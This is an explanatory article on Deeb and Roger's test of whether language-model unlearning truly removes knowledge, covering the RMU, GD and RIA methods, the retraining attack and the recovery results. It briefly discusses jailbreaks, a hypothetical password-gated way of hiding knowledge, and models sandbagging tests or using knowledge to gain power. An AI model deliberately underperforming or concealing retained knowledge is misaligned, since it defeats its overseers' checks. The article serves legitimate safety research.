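# Deeb and Roger's test of whether unlearning removes information from language model weights

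## What unlearning is meant to do, and why its success was in doubt

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen piece of knowledge. It began as a response to privacy rules that let people demand the deletion of data a company has already used for training. Privacy and data removal were still the main focus of research when Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. Safety researchers instead want to use unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge from large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In October 2024 Deeb and Roger, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, asked whether the methods then in use removed knowledge or only stopped models from stating what they still contained. The evidence pointed to the latter. For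 knowledge from the models' main training, retraining on some of the forgotten facts brought accuracy on other forgotten facts back to at least 88% of the comparison level.

### What a model stores, and why refusal leaves it there

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that function, and the version of Meta's Llama 3 that Deeb and Roger mainly used has about eight billion of them. In pretraining, the main training run, developers feed the model an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust the weights step by step to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. If the model completes "The World Health Organization was founded in" with "1948", it does so because of the values pretraining gave its weights. It has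 no table of facts, and there is no obvious place among the weights where the year is stored.

Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, more selective body of text. It adjusts the same weights by the same kind of procedure. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant and to make the assistant refuse certain requests.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them can stay in the weights. People regularly find jailbreaks, which are prompts worded so that the model answers instead of refusing. Anyone who can fine-tune the model can often undo the refusals too. Developers could instead filter the dangerous material out of the training text and pretrain again, but Deeb and Roger consider this impractical because the datasets are so large.

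Unlearning is meant to avoid both problems. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a jailbreak is of little use against a model that lacks the knowledge the attacker wants. They had in mind companies that keep their weights private and let customers fine-tune through an online service. Such a company could run unlearning after a customer fine-tunes the model and before serving it. Their benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, uses four-choice questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Pure guessing scores 25%, so an unlearned model that scores near 25% appears to lack that knowledge.

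### Three ways to unlearn

Unlearning methods usually use two datasets. The forget set contains the facts the model should lose, and the retain set contains material on which the model should not get worse. Deeb and Roger tested three methods that all fine-tune the model, but with different training objectives.

Gradient difference (GD) is the simplest. Training works by reducing a quantity called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. For a single word, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. A model that gives "1948" a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.1 on that word, and one that gives it 1% has a loss of about 4.6. Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. GD reverses the direction for the forget set and keeps it for the retain set, by minimising

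$$\text{Loss}_{GD} = -\text{Loss}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \cdot \text{Loss}_{\text{retain}}$$

The minus sign makes the model worse at predicting the forget set. The retain coefficient, α, sets how much performance on everything else counts in training. With α at zero, the method becomes plain gradient ascent. The loss on a word has no upper limit, since it keeps growing as the word's probability approaches zero, so training can always increase it by pushing the probability lower. This can damage other abilities, because the weights that produce "1948" also help to produce grammar, arithmetic and many other dates. The retain term penalizes that damage. A small α gives stronger forgetting but a worse model, while a large α protects the model but may not remove the facts.

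Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which comes from Li and colleagues, acts inside the model. A language model processes text in a sequence of layers, and each layer hands the next a long list of numbers, its activations. Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, give a plain account of the idea: on forget-set text the activations should be scrambled, and on other text they should stay as they were. The method begins by drawing a random direction *u*, which then stays fixed throughout, and multiplying it by a large number *c*. It runs text from the forget set through the model, reads the activations at one chosen layer, and penalises their distance from *c·u*. It also runs retain-set text through both the model and a frozen copy of the original, and penalises any difference between the two. Writing *h* for the activations of the model in training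 and *h*₀ for those of the frozen copy, the quantity to minimise is

$$\lVert h(x_{\text{forget}}) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha \, \lVert h(x_{\text{retain}}) - h_0(x_{\text{retain}}) \rVert^2$$

averaged over the texts in each set. The retain term has the same purpose as in GD, but it compares activations where GD compares predictions. Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, showed why this spoils the answers: the misdirected activations lower the model's confidence in each next word, and it produces wrong or nonsensical text. RMU was among the strongest methods of 2024, and researchers still use it as a standard test case, for instance in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026).

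Random incorrect answer (RIA) trains the model on false statements. For a four-choice question about the founding of the World Health Organization, Deeb and Roger wrote a sentence for each of the three wrong years ("The WHO was founded in 1949", and so on) and trained the model to lower its loss on all three. A retain term, again with an adjustable coefficient, protects the model's other knowledge. The training is meant to make the false years displace the true one, and because the three sentences contradict each other, it doesn't favor any one of them.

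### Removed and hidden information

All three methods can lower a model's score on the forget set, but the score can fall either because the information is gone from the weights or because the model does not express information that is still there.

Deeb and Roger make the distinction exact with a thought experiment. Suppose the WHO had been founded in 1949. Every encyclopedia in the training text would give 1949, and pretraining would produce slightly different weights. Now apply the same unlearning method in both worlds. If it has removed the fact, nobody could tell from the resulting weights which world they came from. The weights may still differ, because training involves chance, but they may not differ in any way that depends on the year. In symbols, let *Y* be the true answer, *θ* the weights after the original training, and *U* the unlearning process. Removal is complete if and only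 if

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Hidden information is the case where *I* is above zero even though the model's answers give nothing away.

This standard is demanding because it covers every way of examining the weights, including ways that nobody has invented yet. It only makes sense for facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge. A model with a rough knowledge of modern history can rule out 1650 as the year the WHO was founded without having stored anything about the founding, but it cannot use that knowledge to choose between 1948 and 1949.

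A model can keep an ability without showing it, as researchers found in *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*. They suppressed a single internal feature associated with French in Gemma 3, a Google model. The model largely stopped producing French but still understood it as well as before, so anyone judging it only by its writing would have concluded that it had lost the language.

### Why the existing checks could not settle the matter

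Deeb and Roger object to testing unlearning by asking the model about the forgotten facts, because this measures its propensity to use the knowledge, which a method can change by hiding the knowledge without removing it. The result can also depend heavily on how the questions are asked. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examined a version of Llama 2 that two other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The model's score for familiarity with the books had fallen by 77%, but it did about as well as the original model on trivia questions about them and slightly better on short-answer questions.

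A tester can try to extract the information with jailbreaks or by asking in other languages. If this works, the information is still in the model, but failing to extract it proves little because no one can try every possible prompt. RMU held up well against many automated attacks before people broke it with prompts they wrote themselves.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read the right answer from a model's activations while the model processes a question, so it doesn't rely on the model's own answer. Li and colleagues ran probes on models treated with CUT, a close relative of RMU that pushes activations in a calculated direction instead of a random one. The probes scored only slightly above chance, which the researchers took as a sign that CUT did more than mask the knowledge. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because activations are only what the weights produce for a particular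 input. A method that adds enough noise to them can defeat the probe without changing the weights where a fact is stored. Deeb and Roger cite RMU as a counterexample, because probes do badly on RMU models but jailbreaks still work on them.

A more promising check is to train the unlearned model again and see how quickly the lost knowledge returns. If a few steps or a few examples are enough to bring it back, it was probably never removed. But any model will eventually learn a fact that appears in its training text, even if the fact is new to it. To judge whether fifty steps is suspiciously fast, we need to know how long a model without the information would take, and there is no reliable baseline for that. Some methods are also designed to slow later fine-tuning, so they could pass this check without removing the information.

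A second weakness of retraining is that it can teach the model the answers. Lynch and colleagues retrained their model on excerpts from the first three Harry Potter novels, which contain direct answers to some of the questions a tester might ask, such as who Harry's friends are. In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues found that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model they are testing.

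Two papers from the months before October 2024 tried to limit this. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, made a model unlearn Harry Potter text, then retrained it on passages with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. The unlearned model had answered "Emily" when asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, but after the retraining it answered "Hermione Granger". Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, compared RMU and another unlearning method with refusal training. A little further training on unrelated material restored most of the lost score in each case. They concluded that unlearning mainly obscures knowledge, much as refusal training does.

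These results made hiding the more likely explanation, but they did not give a general way to measure it. The passages about Hermione's friends omit her name but are still closely tied to her. Recovery also became harder when Hu and colleagues had unlearned more deeply. Retraining only a little keeps leakage low but may not bring out everything that is hidden. Deeb and Roger wanted to retrain on a larger scale without teaching the answers, so they needed forgotten facts that reveal nothing about each other.

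### Who ran the test, and why they wanted removal

Aghyad Deeb, a researcher at Harvard, worked on the paper as a fellow of MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. Fabien Roger worked on it at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation he had joined in early 2023, and had moved to the AI company Anthropic by the time the paper appeared.

Roger's companion post of October 2024, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, gives preventing misuse as one motive for unlearning. If a model has memorised facts that would help someone do serious harm, removing them ends that risk, whereas a model that only resists current jailbreaks may fail against new ones.

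Roger's other reason is to limit what a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, has available to use. He would remove most of what it knows about its own situation, such as who runs the laboratory that built it, since a model could hardly rediscover that by thinking. He would also remove known classes of software flaws, known persuasion techniques, and accounts of how a misaligned AI might gain power. A capable model could probably work some of these out again, but it would have to reason to do so, and developers who read its written reasoning would have a chance to notice. Models that do security or alignment research would need exemptions, so Roger imagines a developer keeping several variants of one model, each missing different knowledge.

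Roger acknowledges that removing information from a model has limits. It does not prevent the misuse of knowledge the model is allowed to keep. For example, a model that helps students with hacking exercises has the knowledge needed to help a criminal. A model could also relearn the removed information from a document it is given, or work it out again. Roger expects models to be able to rediscover more as AI becomes more powerful, and he does not think removal would reduce the risk of takeover by a radically superintelligent system. He thinks it can help before then, when models are already dangerous and very useful but still depend on much of what they have memorised.

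## How the test separates removed facts from hidden ones

### From a definition to a score

Nobody can check directly whether an unlearning method meets the standard for complete removal, I(U(θ), Y) = 0. In the World Health Organization example, a researcher would have to pretrain many models in each of the two worlds, unlearn the fact in all of them, and look for any systematic difference between the two groups of weights. Deeb and Roger instead take one unlearned model and try to recover the answer from it.

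If they succeed, that puts a lower limit on the information in the weights. Suppose 1948 and 1949 are equally likely beforehand, so that the answer is worth one bit. If someone who has the weights can name the right year with probability *p*, a standard result called Fano's inequality gives

$$I \ge 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The lower bound on the remaining information is zero for coin-flipping (*p* = 0.5), about 0.53 bits at *p* = 0.9, and one bit when the person is always right. High accuracy therefore shows that information is still there. Accuracy near chance suggests that little is left, but it sets no upper limit because the person may have used the wrong method.

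Deeb and Roger frame the test as a contest between a developer and an attacker. The developer picks a set of independent facts that the model knows. Independent here means that nobody could realistically guess one of the facts from all the others plus the rest of the training data. The developer splits them at random into two parts, T and V, and unlearns both. The attacker gets the unlearned weights and the facts in T, and tries to recover V. The developer is looking for the unlearning method

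$$U^* = \operatorname*{argmin}_{U} \max_{\text{Attack}} \mathbb{E}_{(V,T)} \left[ \text{Accuracy}_{V} \left( \text{Attack}_{T} \left( U_{T \cup V}(\theta) \right) \right) \right]$$

The expression in square brackets is the accuracy on V after the developer has applied unlearning to all the facts and the attacker has used T to attack the resulting model. The 𝔼 averages this accuracy over random splits of the facts. The attacker chooses the attack that gives the highest score, and the developer chooses the unlearning method that makes that highest score as low as possible, so stopping only weak attacks doesn't improve a method's result.

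Deeb and Roger use an attack called retraining on T (RTT), in which they fine-tune the unlearned model on the facts in T and then measure its accuracy on V. Nobody can try every attack, and a cleverer one might recover more information.

RTT should work when unlearning has given the model a general tendency not to produce certain answers. Training the model to answer the questions in T weakens that tendency, so the answers in V should come back too, because the same unlearning suppressed both. If unlearning has erased the facts, training on T restores only the answers in T. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger adds that the test should be fairly robust to sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. The questions in T and V are of the same kind, so a model trained to perform as well as it can on T should also do so on V.

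The facts are independent of each other. Learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help a model work out when Pac-Man came out, and neither does learning six hundred other facts of that sort. The tester can therefore retrain the model on all of them, several times over, without teaching it the held-out facts, V. This holds only if the same training would not raise the score on V of a model that had never learned either set of facts.

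### Four sets of facts

Ideally, the facts would share little information, the model would know them from pretraining, and they would resemble what developers want to unlearn in practice. No single dataset meets all three conditions well, so Deeb and Roger used four.

The Years dataset pairs major twentieth-century events with the years they happened. Its facts are independent of one another because the questions ask for the exact year. For the question about Juan Carlos, the options are 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978, so knowing roughly when Franco's rule ended doesn't help much.

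MMLU is a widely used test of general knowledge with exam-style questions on dozens of subjects. Deeb and Roger grouped the subjects into ten categories with little overlap. They used four as T, one as V and the other five as the retain set, so T and V never share a subject. One of their example pairs is a fact about the resistance in a wattmeter, which measures electrical power, and a fact about Bill Clinton's leadership style.

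WMDP-Deduped is closest to the intended use, but it took the most work to make its questions independent. The original benchmark has near-identical questions, and others that test a skill and share a template. Deeb and Roger removed the skill questions by searching for typical phrases. To find duplicates, they used an OpenAI model that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, and they dropped questions whose lists were too similar to another question's. Their threshold was so strict that most of the discarded questions were not duplicates. Only 785 of 3,260 questions remained, and a manual check of the closest remaining pairs found none that seemed to be about the same fact.

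Random Birthdays pairs randomly generated names with random birth years ("Aidan Li was born in 1965"). Because the years are random, no pair can carry information about another. The drawback is that no model contains these facts beforehand, so Deeb and Roger had to fine-tune the model on them first. They later corrected a version of the dataset that contained duplicate names. The idea for the dataset came from TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors.

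The retain set for Years and WMDP-Deduped is FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. The retain set for Random Birthdays is a selection of MMLU categories.

### How the retraining runs

Each dataset has five splits of 157 questions. Four form T (628 questions), and the fifth is V. The main model is Llama 3. Before retraining, Deeb and Roger set the strength of each unlearning method so that accuracy on the retain set falls by no more than 5%.

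Unlearning and testing use different formats, because a method that only disrupts one way of stating a fact should not get credit for removing it. For unlearning, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrote each question as several plain statements, such as "In 1975, Juan Carlos I assumed the role of King of Spain". Retraining and scoring use multiple-choice questions with four options.

Deeb and Roger retrain the model on T at six learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. The rates double from 1e-7 up to 3.2e-6. At each rate the model goes through T six times, and they measure its accuracy on V after every pass. They keep the highest accuracy across all passes and rates, then repeat the process with a second split as V and average the two results. Testing each unlearned model therefore takes twelve fine-tuning runs, which is far more work than asking it questions.

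Two splits give 314 scored questions, for which the margin of error is at most

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{4 \times 314}} \approx 0.055$$

or about 5.5 percentage points. This covers the luck of having only 314 questions. It does not cover the choice of the best result from 36 readings (six rates times six passes), which Deeb and Roger make on V itself. An attacker would want the best result, so the choice makes sense, but it also pushes scores up a little. Even a model that knew none of the answers would probably end up somewhat above 25%.

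### The recovery rate

Deeb and Roger summarize each result as a recovery rate:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after RTT}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after RTT}}$$

A high rate means that unlearning removed little information. The rate is easy to misread because a model with none of the facts still gets a quarter of the questions right by guessing. The numbers in the table are invented and assume that the original model scores 65% after RTT.

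| Unlearned model's accuracy on V after RTT | Recovery rate | Share of the original's accuracy above chance |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 100% | 100% |
| 57.2% | 88% | about 80% |
| 45% | 69% | 50% |
| 25% (pure guessing) | 38% | 0% |

In this example, a recovery rate of 88% means that the model has regained about four-fifths of its original accuracy above chance. A model that guessed at random would still have a rate of 38%. This baseline is higher when the original model's score is lower, so the same rate can mean different amounts of recovery on different datasets.

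The denominator is the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. The paper's abstract calls this "pre-unlearning accuracy", which could suggest the original model's accuracy without retraining. Comparing two retrained models is fairer because retraining on 628 questions may also make the original model better at the format.

Later papers sometimes define recovery differently. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) also uses RTT, but measures recovery as the accuracy after RTT minus the accuracy just after unlearning. Suppose a weak method lowers a model's score only from 65% to 55%, and RTT raises it to 57.2%. Subtraction gives a recovery of only 2.2 points, which looks like robust unlearning, while Deeb and Roger's ratio gives 88%.

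### Could the retraining teach the answers?

Feng and colleagues raise the most serious challenge to tests of this kind. They argue that retraining can teach a model the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They used Phi-1.5, a small language model released before the TOFU benchmark, so it could not have learned about TOFU's invented authors. They turned the benchmark into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them, and tested it on held-out questions about other invented people. Its accuracy rose significantly. Since the model had no knowledge of these people to recover, the fine-tuning itself must have helped it choose the right options.

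Feng and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations in the data. They don't say which ones, but the right options might tend to be longer than the wrong ones, for example, or an author's birthplace might hint at the name. A model that learns such a pattern from one set of questions can use it on the next, even though the two sets are about unrelated people.

They did not rerun RTT, but the same thing could happen there. In Years, for instance, if the correct year tended to fall in the middle of the four options, training on T would teach the model to avoid the earliest and latest options.

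Deeb and Roger checked this directly for one dataset, Random Birthdays. They took a model that had never seen the birthdays, trained it on T, and scored it on V. Its highest accuracy was 31.2%, about six points above chance, and picking the best of many measurements could account for much of that gap. So for this dataset, practice with the format and any patterns in the options add very little to accuracy on V.

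Years, MMLU and WMDP-Deduped have no such control, and the headline figure of at least 88% comes from these three. A control would need a model whose pretraining had left out the facts in question. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues explain in *From Dormant to Deleted* that this is hard to arrange for language models, because it is difficult to find every training text that contributed to a piece of knowledge, and a model can infer things that no text stated. They instead studied image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. After unlearning, the classifiers recognized about 50% of a set of unusual aeroplane pictures. Further training on only other pictures raised this to nearly 100%, while a model that had never seen the forgotten pictures stayed at 50% after the same training, so the recovery in this case clearly came from what unlearning had left behind.

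The never-taught classifier's 50% also shows that chance can be too low a baseline. Guessing among ten kinds of object would give 10%, but the classifier had learned enough from other aeroplanes to do much better. MMLU probably has the same problem, because a student who knows some physics can work out certain answers without having memorized them. That makes MMLU a worse fit than Years for the formal definition, which covers only unguessable facts.

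Leakage may well inflate the recovery rates, but it is unlikely to explain most of the recovery on Years. In the invented example, the original model scores 65% and the unlearned one 57.2%. If a never-taught model scored 31.2%, as with the birthdays, the unlearned model would have recovered 77% of the gap between ignorance and full knowledge, instead of 80%. For that share to drop to half, the never-taught model would have to score about 49%. A score that high is hard to believe for exact years, though less so for MMLU.

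Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, ran a never-taught control on TOFU, using written answers instead of multiple choice. They asked for the full names of invented authors and counted an answer as correct only if it contained the exact name. A model trained on TOFU without those authors produced none of the names at any point during retraining, whether on other facts about the same authors or on similar questions about different ones. Unlearned models did recover names. The leakage that Feng and colleagues found is therefore probably due more to multiple-choice questions than to fine-tuning in general, since a pattern in the options can help a model choose between four names but can't help it write a name like "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" without options.

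When facts predict one another, a researcher can build the control into the measure. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, did this for knowledge-graph embeddings, models that store facts as links between things, such as (Paris, capital of, France). They gave the same further training to an unlearned model and to a model trained without the forgotten facts, then subtracted the second model's gain from the first's. To use invented scores, if the unlearned model rises from 30% to 57% and the other from 25% to 31%, only 21 of the 27 points count as a failure to forget.

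Feng and colleagues also found that the result can depend on how the tester reads a multiple-choice answer. The tester can take the letter, A to D, to which the model gives the highest probability, or compare the probabilities of the full answer texts. After retraining, unlearned models regained most of the original score by letter but not always by text. RTT also uses multiple choice, so a high score on V does not guarantee that the model could write out the answer without being shown the options. This affects how useful the recovered knowledge would be to someone more than it affects whether the information is gone, because a model cannot keep picking the right letter without information about which one is right.

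### Could true removal leave a hole that refills?

A reader of *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* also worried that RTT could count a true removal as a failure. Even if a perfect method cut everything about Harry Potter out of a model, it might leave a hole in the shape of Harry Potter, and a little training on related text could then restore the missing information.

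Roger was not convinced that this would make the test too strict. He replied that if fine-tuning can easily recover the knowledge from the hole that unlearning leaves, someone misusing the model might manage it too, and so might a misaligned model that noticed the hole. He gave the example of an editing tool that replaces every fact about Harry Potter with its opposite. Anyone who saw the pattern could recover the facts by reversing them.

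The formal definition supports him as long as the facts are independent. T contains nothing about V, so if the model answers V correctly after training on T, its weights must have held something that depended on those answers. If the gap left by unlearning determines the missing year, the weights still store the year. The objection has more force for a novel, where characters and events are connected and a few passages let a reader guess others, which is a reason to choose the facts carefully.

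### What the test can miss

A low score on V does not prove that the facts were removed. Deeb and Roger give the example of a method that hides each fact in a different part of the model, such as a different layer. Training on T might then uncover the facts in T and leave those in V hidden.

In the discussion under his post, Roger describes a worse case, a hypothetical method that makes a model forget a topic unless the prompt contains a password and also makes this behaviour resistant to fine-tuning. The information would still be in the weights, but RTT would not recover it. He thinks the danger is small for now, because he considers it hopeless to make a model resist fine-tuning by an attacker with full access and decent resources. If developers found a way to do this, a low score after RTT could mean either that the facts were gone or that the model had become hard to retrain.

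Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, used their own test to measure how often models pass without the information being fully removed. They taught small language models invented facts, produced 820 unlearned versions, and checked whether each version still predicted the forgotten facts more easily than similar facts it had never been trained on. They found no significant sign of this in 322 versions. But only 28% of those 322 were close enough to the never-taught state that the remaining difference could be ordinary variation between training runs, so for the rest, passing did not show that the facts had been removed.

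The need for independent facts also limits what the test can cover. Much of what developers might want a model to lose is skills, and Deeb and Roger say their evaluation does not cover those. To test whether a model had lost the ability to program, a tester would have to retrain it on some programming tasks and score it on others, but the first set would teach much of what the second requires. Roger thinks developers could still remove skills in principle, since writing Python depends on knowing its syntax and some common patterns, which a developer could try to unlearn like other facts. Testing whether that had worked would take another method, because nearly every Python exercise shows the model the syntax again.

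## What came back and what did not

### Facts from pretraining

Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods on three sets of facts that Llama 3 had learned in pretraining: Years, MMLU and WMDP-Deduped. In all nine combinations, the recovery rate was at least 88%. Retain accuracy could fall by at most 5% of its starting value, so a model that began at 60% on the retain questions could drop no lower than 57%.

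Even the lowest of these rates, 88%, is hard to distinguish from complete recovery. If the original model scores 65% after retraining, the unlearned model at that rate scores 7.8 points lower. Each score has a margin of error of up to 5.5 points. If the two errors are independent, the margin for the difference is up to 5.5 × √2, which is also about 7.8 points.

RMU and GD give the clearest evidence of facts being hidden rather than removed. Both lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts, so someone who only asked the models questions would have thought the unlearning had worked, but RTT then brought accuracy back close to its original level. RIA lowered accuracy less to begin with. A method that did nothing would have a recovery rate of 100%, so RIA's high rate mostly shows that training on wrong answers had little effect on the facts. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from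 LLM weights*, Roger still counts teaching false facts among the promising routes to removal, but he acknowledges that this simple version failed.

### Stronger unlearning did not help

The retain term might have caused the methods to fail. To test this, Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the Years dataset with retain coefficients between 0 and 1,000.

As Deeb and Roger lowered the coefficient to strengthen the unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten years fell first, while retain accuracy was still fairly high. At the strongest settings, retain accuracy fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing. Even then, RTT recovered much of what the model was supposed to forget. Across the other datasets and methods, RTT often recovered the facts even without a retain term. The need to preserve other abilities therefore doesn't explain why the methods failed to remove the facts.

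However, the sweep only covers settings that do more damage than those in the main experiment, and *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) argues that allowing a 5% loss was already too much.

### The choice of text, and a model from RMU's inventors

The result might also depend on the text used for unlearning. On WMDP-Deduped, Deeb and Roger compared GPT-4o's plain sentences with the multiple-choice questions themselves and with the documents that come with the WMDP benchmark, which cover related material but don't necessarily contain the same facts. The GPT-4o sentences gave the best balance across methods.

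RMU did better than GD with the related documents. GD did best when unlearning, retraining and scoring all used multiple-choice questions and training used only the loss on the answer. Deeb and Roger suggest that RMU's effect may spread further beyond the exact text it trains on. The choice of text mostly did not change the conclusion, although Feng and colleagues found in their own experiments that the success of retraining varied a lot with the format.

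Unlearning on a whole sentence may also be less effective because it includes irrelevant words. In "The WHO was founded in 1949", only the year is the information to be removed. Deeb and Roger reran GD and RIA with the loss restricted to the year, and the results did not change significantly.

Deeb and Roger also varied the RTT attack by training the model to predict only the letter of the right option, the letter and the answer, or the whole question followed by both. Another version used plain text worded differently from the text used for unlearning. Training on the whole question, letter and answer recovered the most information.

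Deeb and Roger also tested an RMU model released by Li and colleagues, who invented the method. It was a version of Zephyr, a chat model with about seven billion weights. RTT with WMDP-Deduped recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the recovery was not due to Deeb and Roger applying RMU badly.

### Can the test find facts that are well hidden?

A model that hides facts might suppress all birthdays, for example, or only those of particular people. RTT might fail in the second case if each fact is blocked separately. To test that case, Deeb and Roger built a model using invented birthdays.

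The eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3 has 32 layers. Deeb and Roger first held the last sixteen fixed and taught the model the birthdays until it reached 98% accuracy. They then fixed the first sixteen and applied GD to the last sixteen. This left the birthdays in the first half of the model, and only the second half could learn to suppress them. The retain set consisted of other people's invented birthdays, so the model could not succeed by refusing to give any birthday.

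Producing this kind of hiding took an extensive search for suitable settings, then several attempts with the best ones. RTT did not need repeated attempts. In the successful version, accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and RTT raised it to 83%. In the 2024 version of the experiment, which used birthday data that later proved faulty, accuracy fell to 32% and RTT raised it to 92%.

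The result is encouraging for RTT, but the test still missed some of the information. All of it was available, because the first half of the model had not changed since it learned the birthdays. Putting the original second half back would have restored the 98%, and RTT fell 15 points short of that. Deeb and Roger also caution that a model they built to hide facts in this way may not resemble one that comes to hide them through ordinary unlearning.

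Their second stress test used RepNoise, a method designed to make models resist fine-tuning. It adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material so that later training has less information to use. Deeb and Roger took a model provided by RepNoise's inventors, divided its data into parts that share little information, and tried many more learning rates and training lengths than in their main experiments. With the right settings, accuracy rose as high as when they fine-tuned the original model.

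RepNoise shows why the attacker needs to search learning rates thoroughly. A tester who tried only a few might have credited it with removing information that could still be recovered. Deeb and Roger mention another defence, Tampering Attack Resistance, but its inventors had already shown that it fails against fine-tuning that trains only a small number of weights.

### The error in the birthday data

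The 2024 versions of the paper reported that RTT recovered the forgotten facts on all four datasets, including Random Birthdays. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* likewise reported that no method came close to halving accuracy on V after retraining, on any of the datasets.

Deeb and Roger had submitted the paper to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference, and a reviewer asked about duplicate names in Random Birthdays. Deeb and Roger found that a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays. They replaced the duplicates with new, unique pairs, reran the experiments, and published the corrected results in February 2025.

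The results for pretrained facts did not change. The recovery rate for the birthdays fell below 35% with GD and RIA but stayed high with RMU, so only GD and RIA seemed to have removed the birthdays.

Because the original model's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, a recovery rate below 35% means that accuracy on V was also below 35%. That is less than four points above the never-taught model's 31.2%, a difference within the margin of error, so RTT recovered little or no knowledge of the birthdays from the unlearned models.

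A low score after RTT can also mean that the attack failed, but two other results make that less likely here. RTT recovered the birthdays after RMU, so it can work on this dataset. It also recovered most of them in the stress test, which used GD on the same kind of facts. The main difference is that GD could change all the layers in the main experiment but only the second half in the stress test, and the birthdays survived in the half it could not change.

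Deeb and Roger do not explain how a few duplicate names could have had such a large effect. The reason is not obvious, because if a name appears in T with one birth year and in V with another, learning the first year should not help the model with the second. They do report that the new result held up over several rounds of fine-tuning and unlearning.

### Why were the birthdays easier to remove?

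The birthdays differ from the other facts in at least two ways. The model learned them in fine-tuning, and they are invented and random. Either difference could explain the result.

When a reader asked whether the randomness of the facts or the fine-tuning mattered, Roger answered that it was probably a bit of both, but guessed that fine-tuning accounted for most of the effect. Language models memorize random strings such as phone numbers during pretraining even when these appear only a few times, so randomness alone doesn't prevent a fact from being stored. Earlier work had also found that the effects of fine-tuning are easy to reverse.

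In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models in small, artificial settings and examined what had changed inside. Fine-tuning usually left the models' existing abilities intact and added a small change on top, which they call a wrapper, that made those abilities seem to have changed. When they fine-tuned the models again on a task that needed an ability the wrapper had hidden, that ability came back after only a few training steps.

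This fits both halves of Deeb and Roger's results, though it explains the return of pretrained facts more directly. Unlearning is a kind of fine-tuning. If it only puts a wrapper over pretrained facts, a little more training should bring them back, as RTT did. The model learned the birthdays through fine-tuning, so they may have been part of a shallow change that GD and RIA could undo. But Jain and colleagues studied what happens to existing abilities, and their results don't show how a model stores hundreds of new facts.

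The wrapper account might also explain why RMU did worse on the birthdays. GD and RIA train the model directly on sentences about birth years, which is close to reversing or overwriting the original training. RMU scrambles activations at one layer and may leave what the model learned in place.

A later commenter on Roger's post proposed that the key factor was the randomness of the birthdays. Because the birthdays are unrelated, the model must memorize each one separately, which could make each easier to erase. For the same reason, training the model on the birthdays in T might not help it recover those in V.

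Roger found this plausible but doubted that it was the main reason. The facts in Years are also largely unrelated to one another, yet recovery was low for the birthdays and about equally high for Years, WMDP-Deduped and MMLU. If isolation made facts easier to remove, recovery should have increased gradually across the four datasets in that order. The second part of the proposal is also hard to reconcile with the RMU result and the stress test, because in both, training on some birthdays revived others.

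How often a model has seen a fact may also affect how hard the fact is to unlearn. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) reports that when small GPT-2 models were trained from scratch on invented biographies, the ones that appeared more often were harder to unlearn. All the biographies were invented, so this difference cannot come from some being real and others made up. The same pattern held for real knowledge in a larger model, OLMo-7B. A famous event such as Juan Carlos's accession appears in many documents, so repetition during pretraining could account for some of the gap between Years and the birthdays.

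Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, compared pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge more directly. They used two models that process both images and text, and matched real faces with invented people and real landmarks with fictitious ones. The models' knowledge of the real subjects came from pretraining, and the researchers added knowledge of the invented ones by fine-tuning. With the same unlearning method and settings, the fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first pass through the data, while the pretrained knowledge faded much more slowly.

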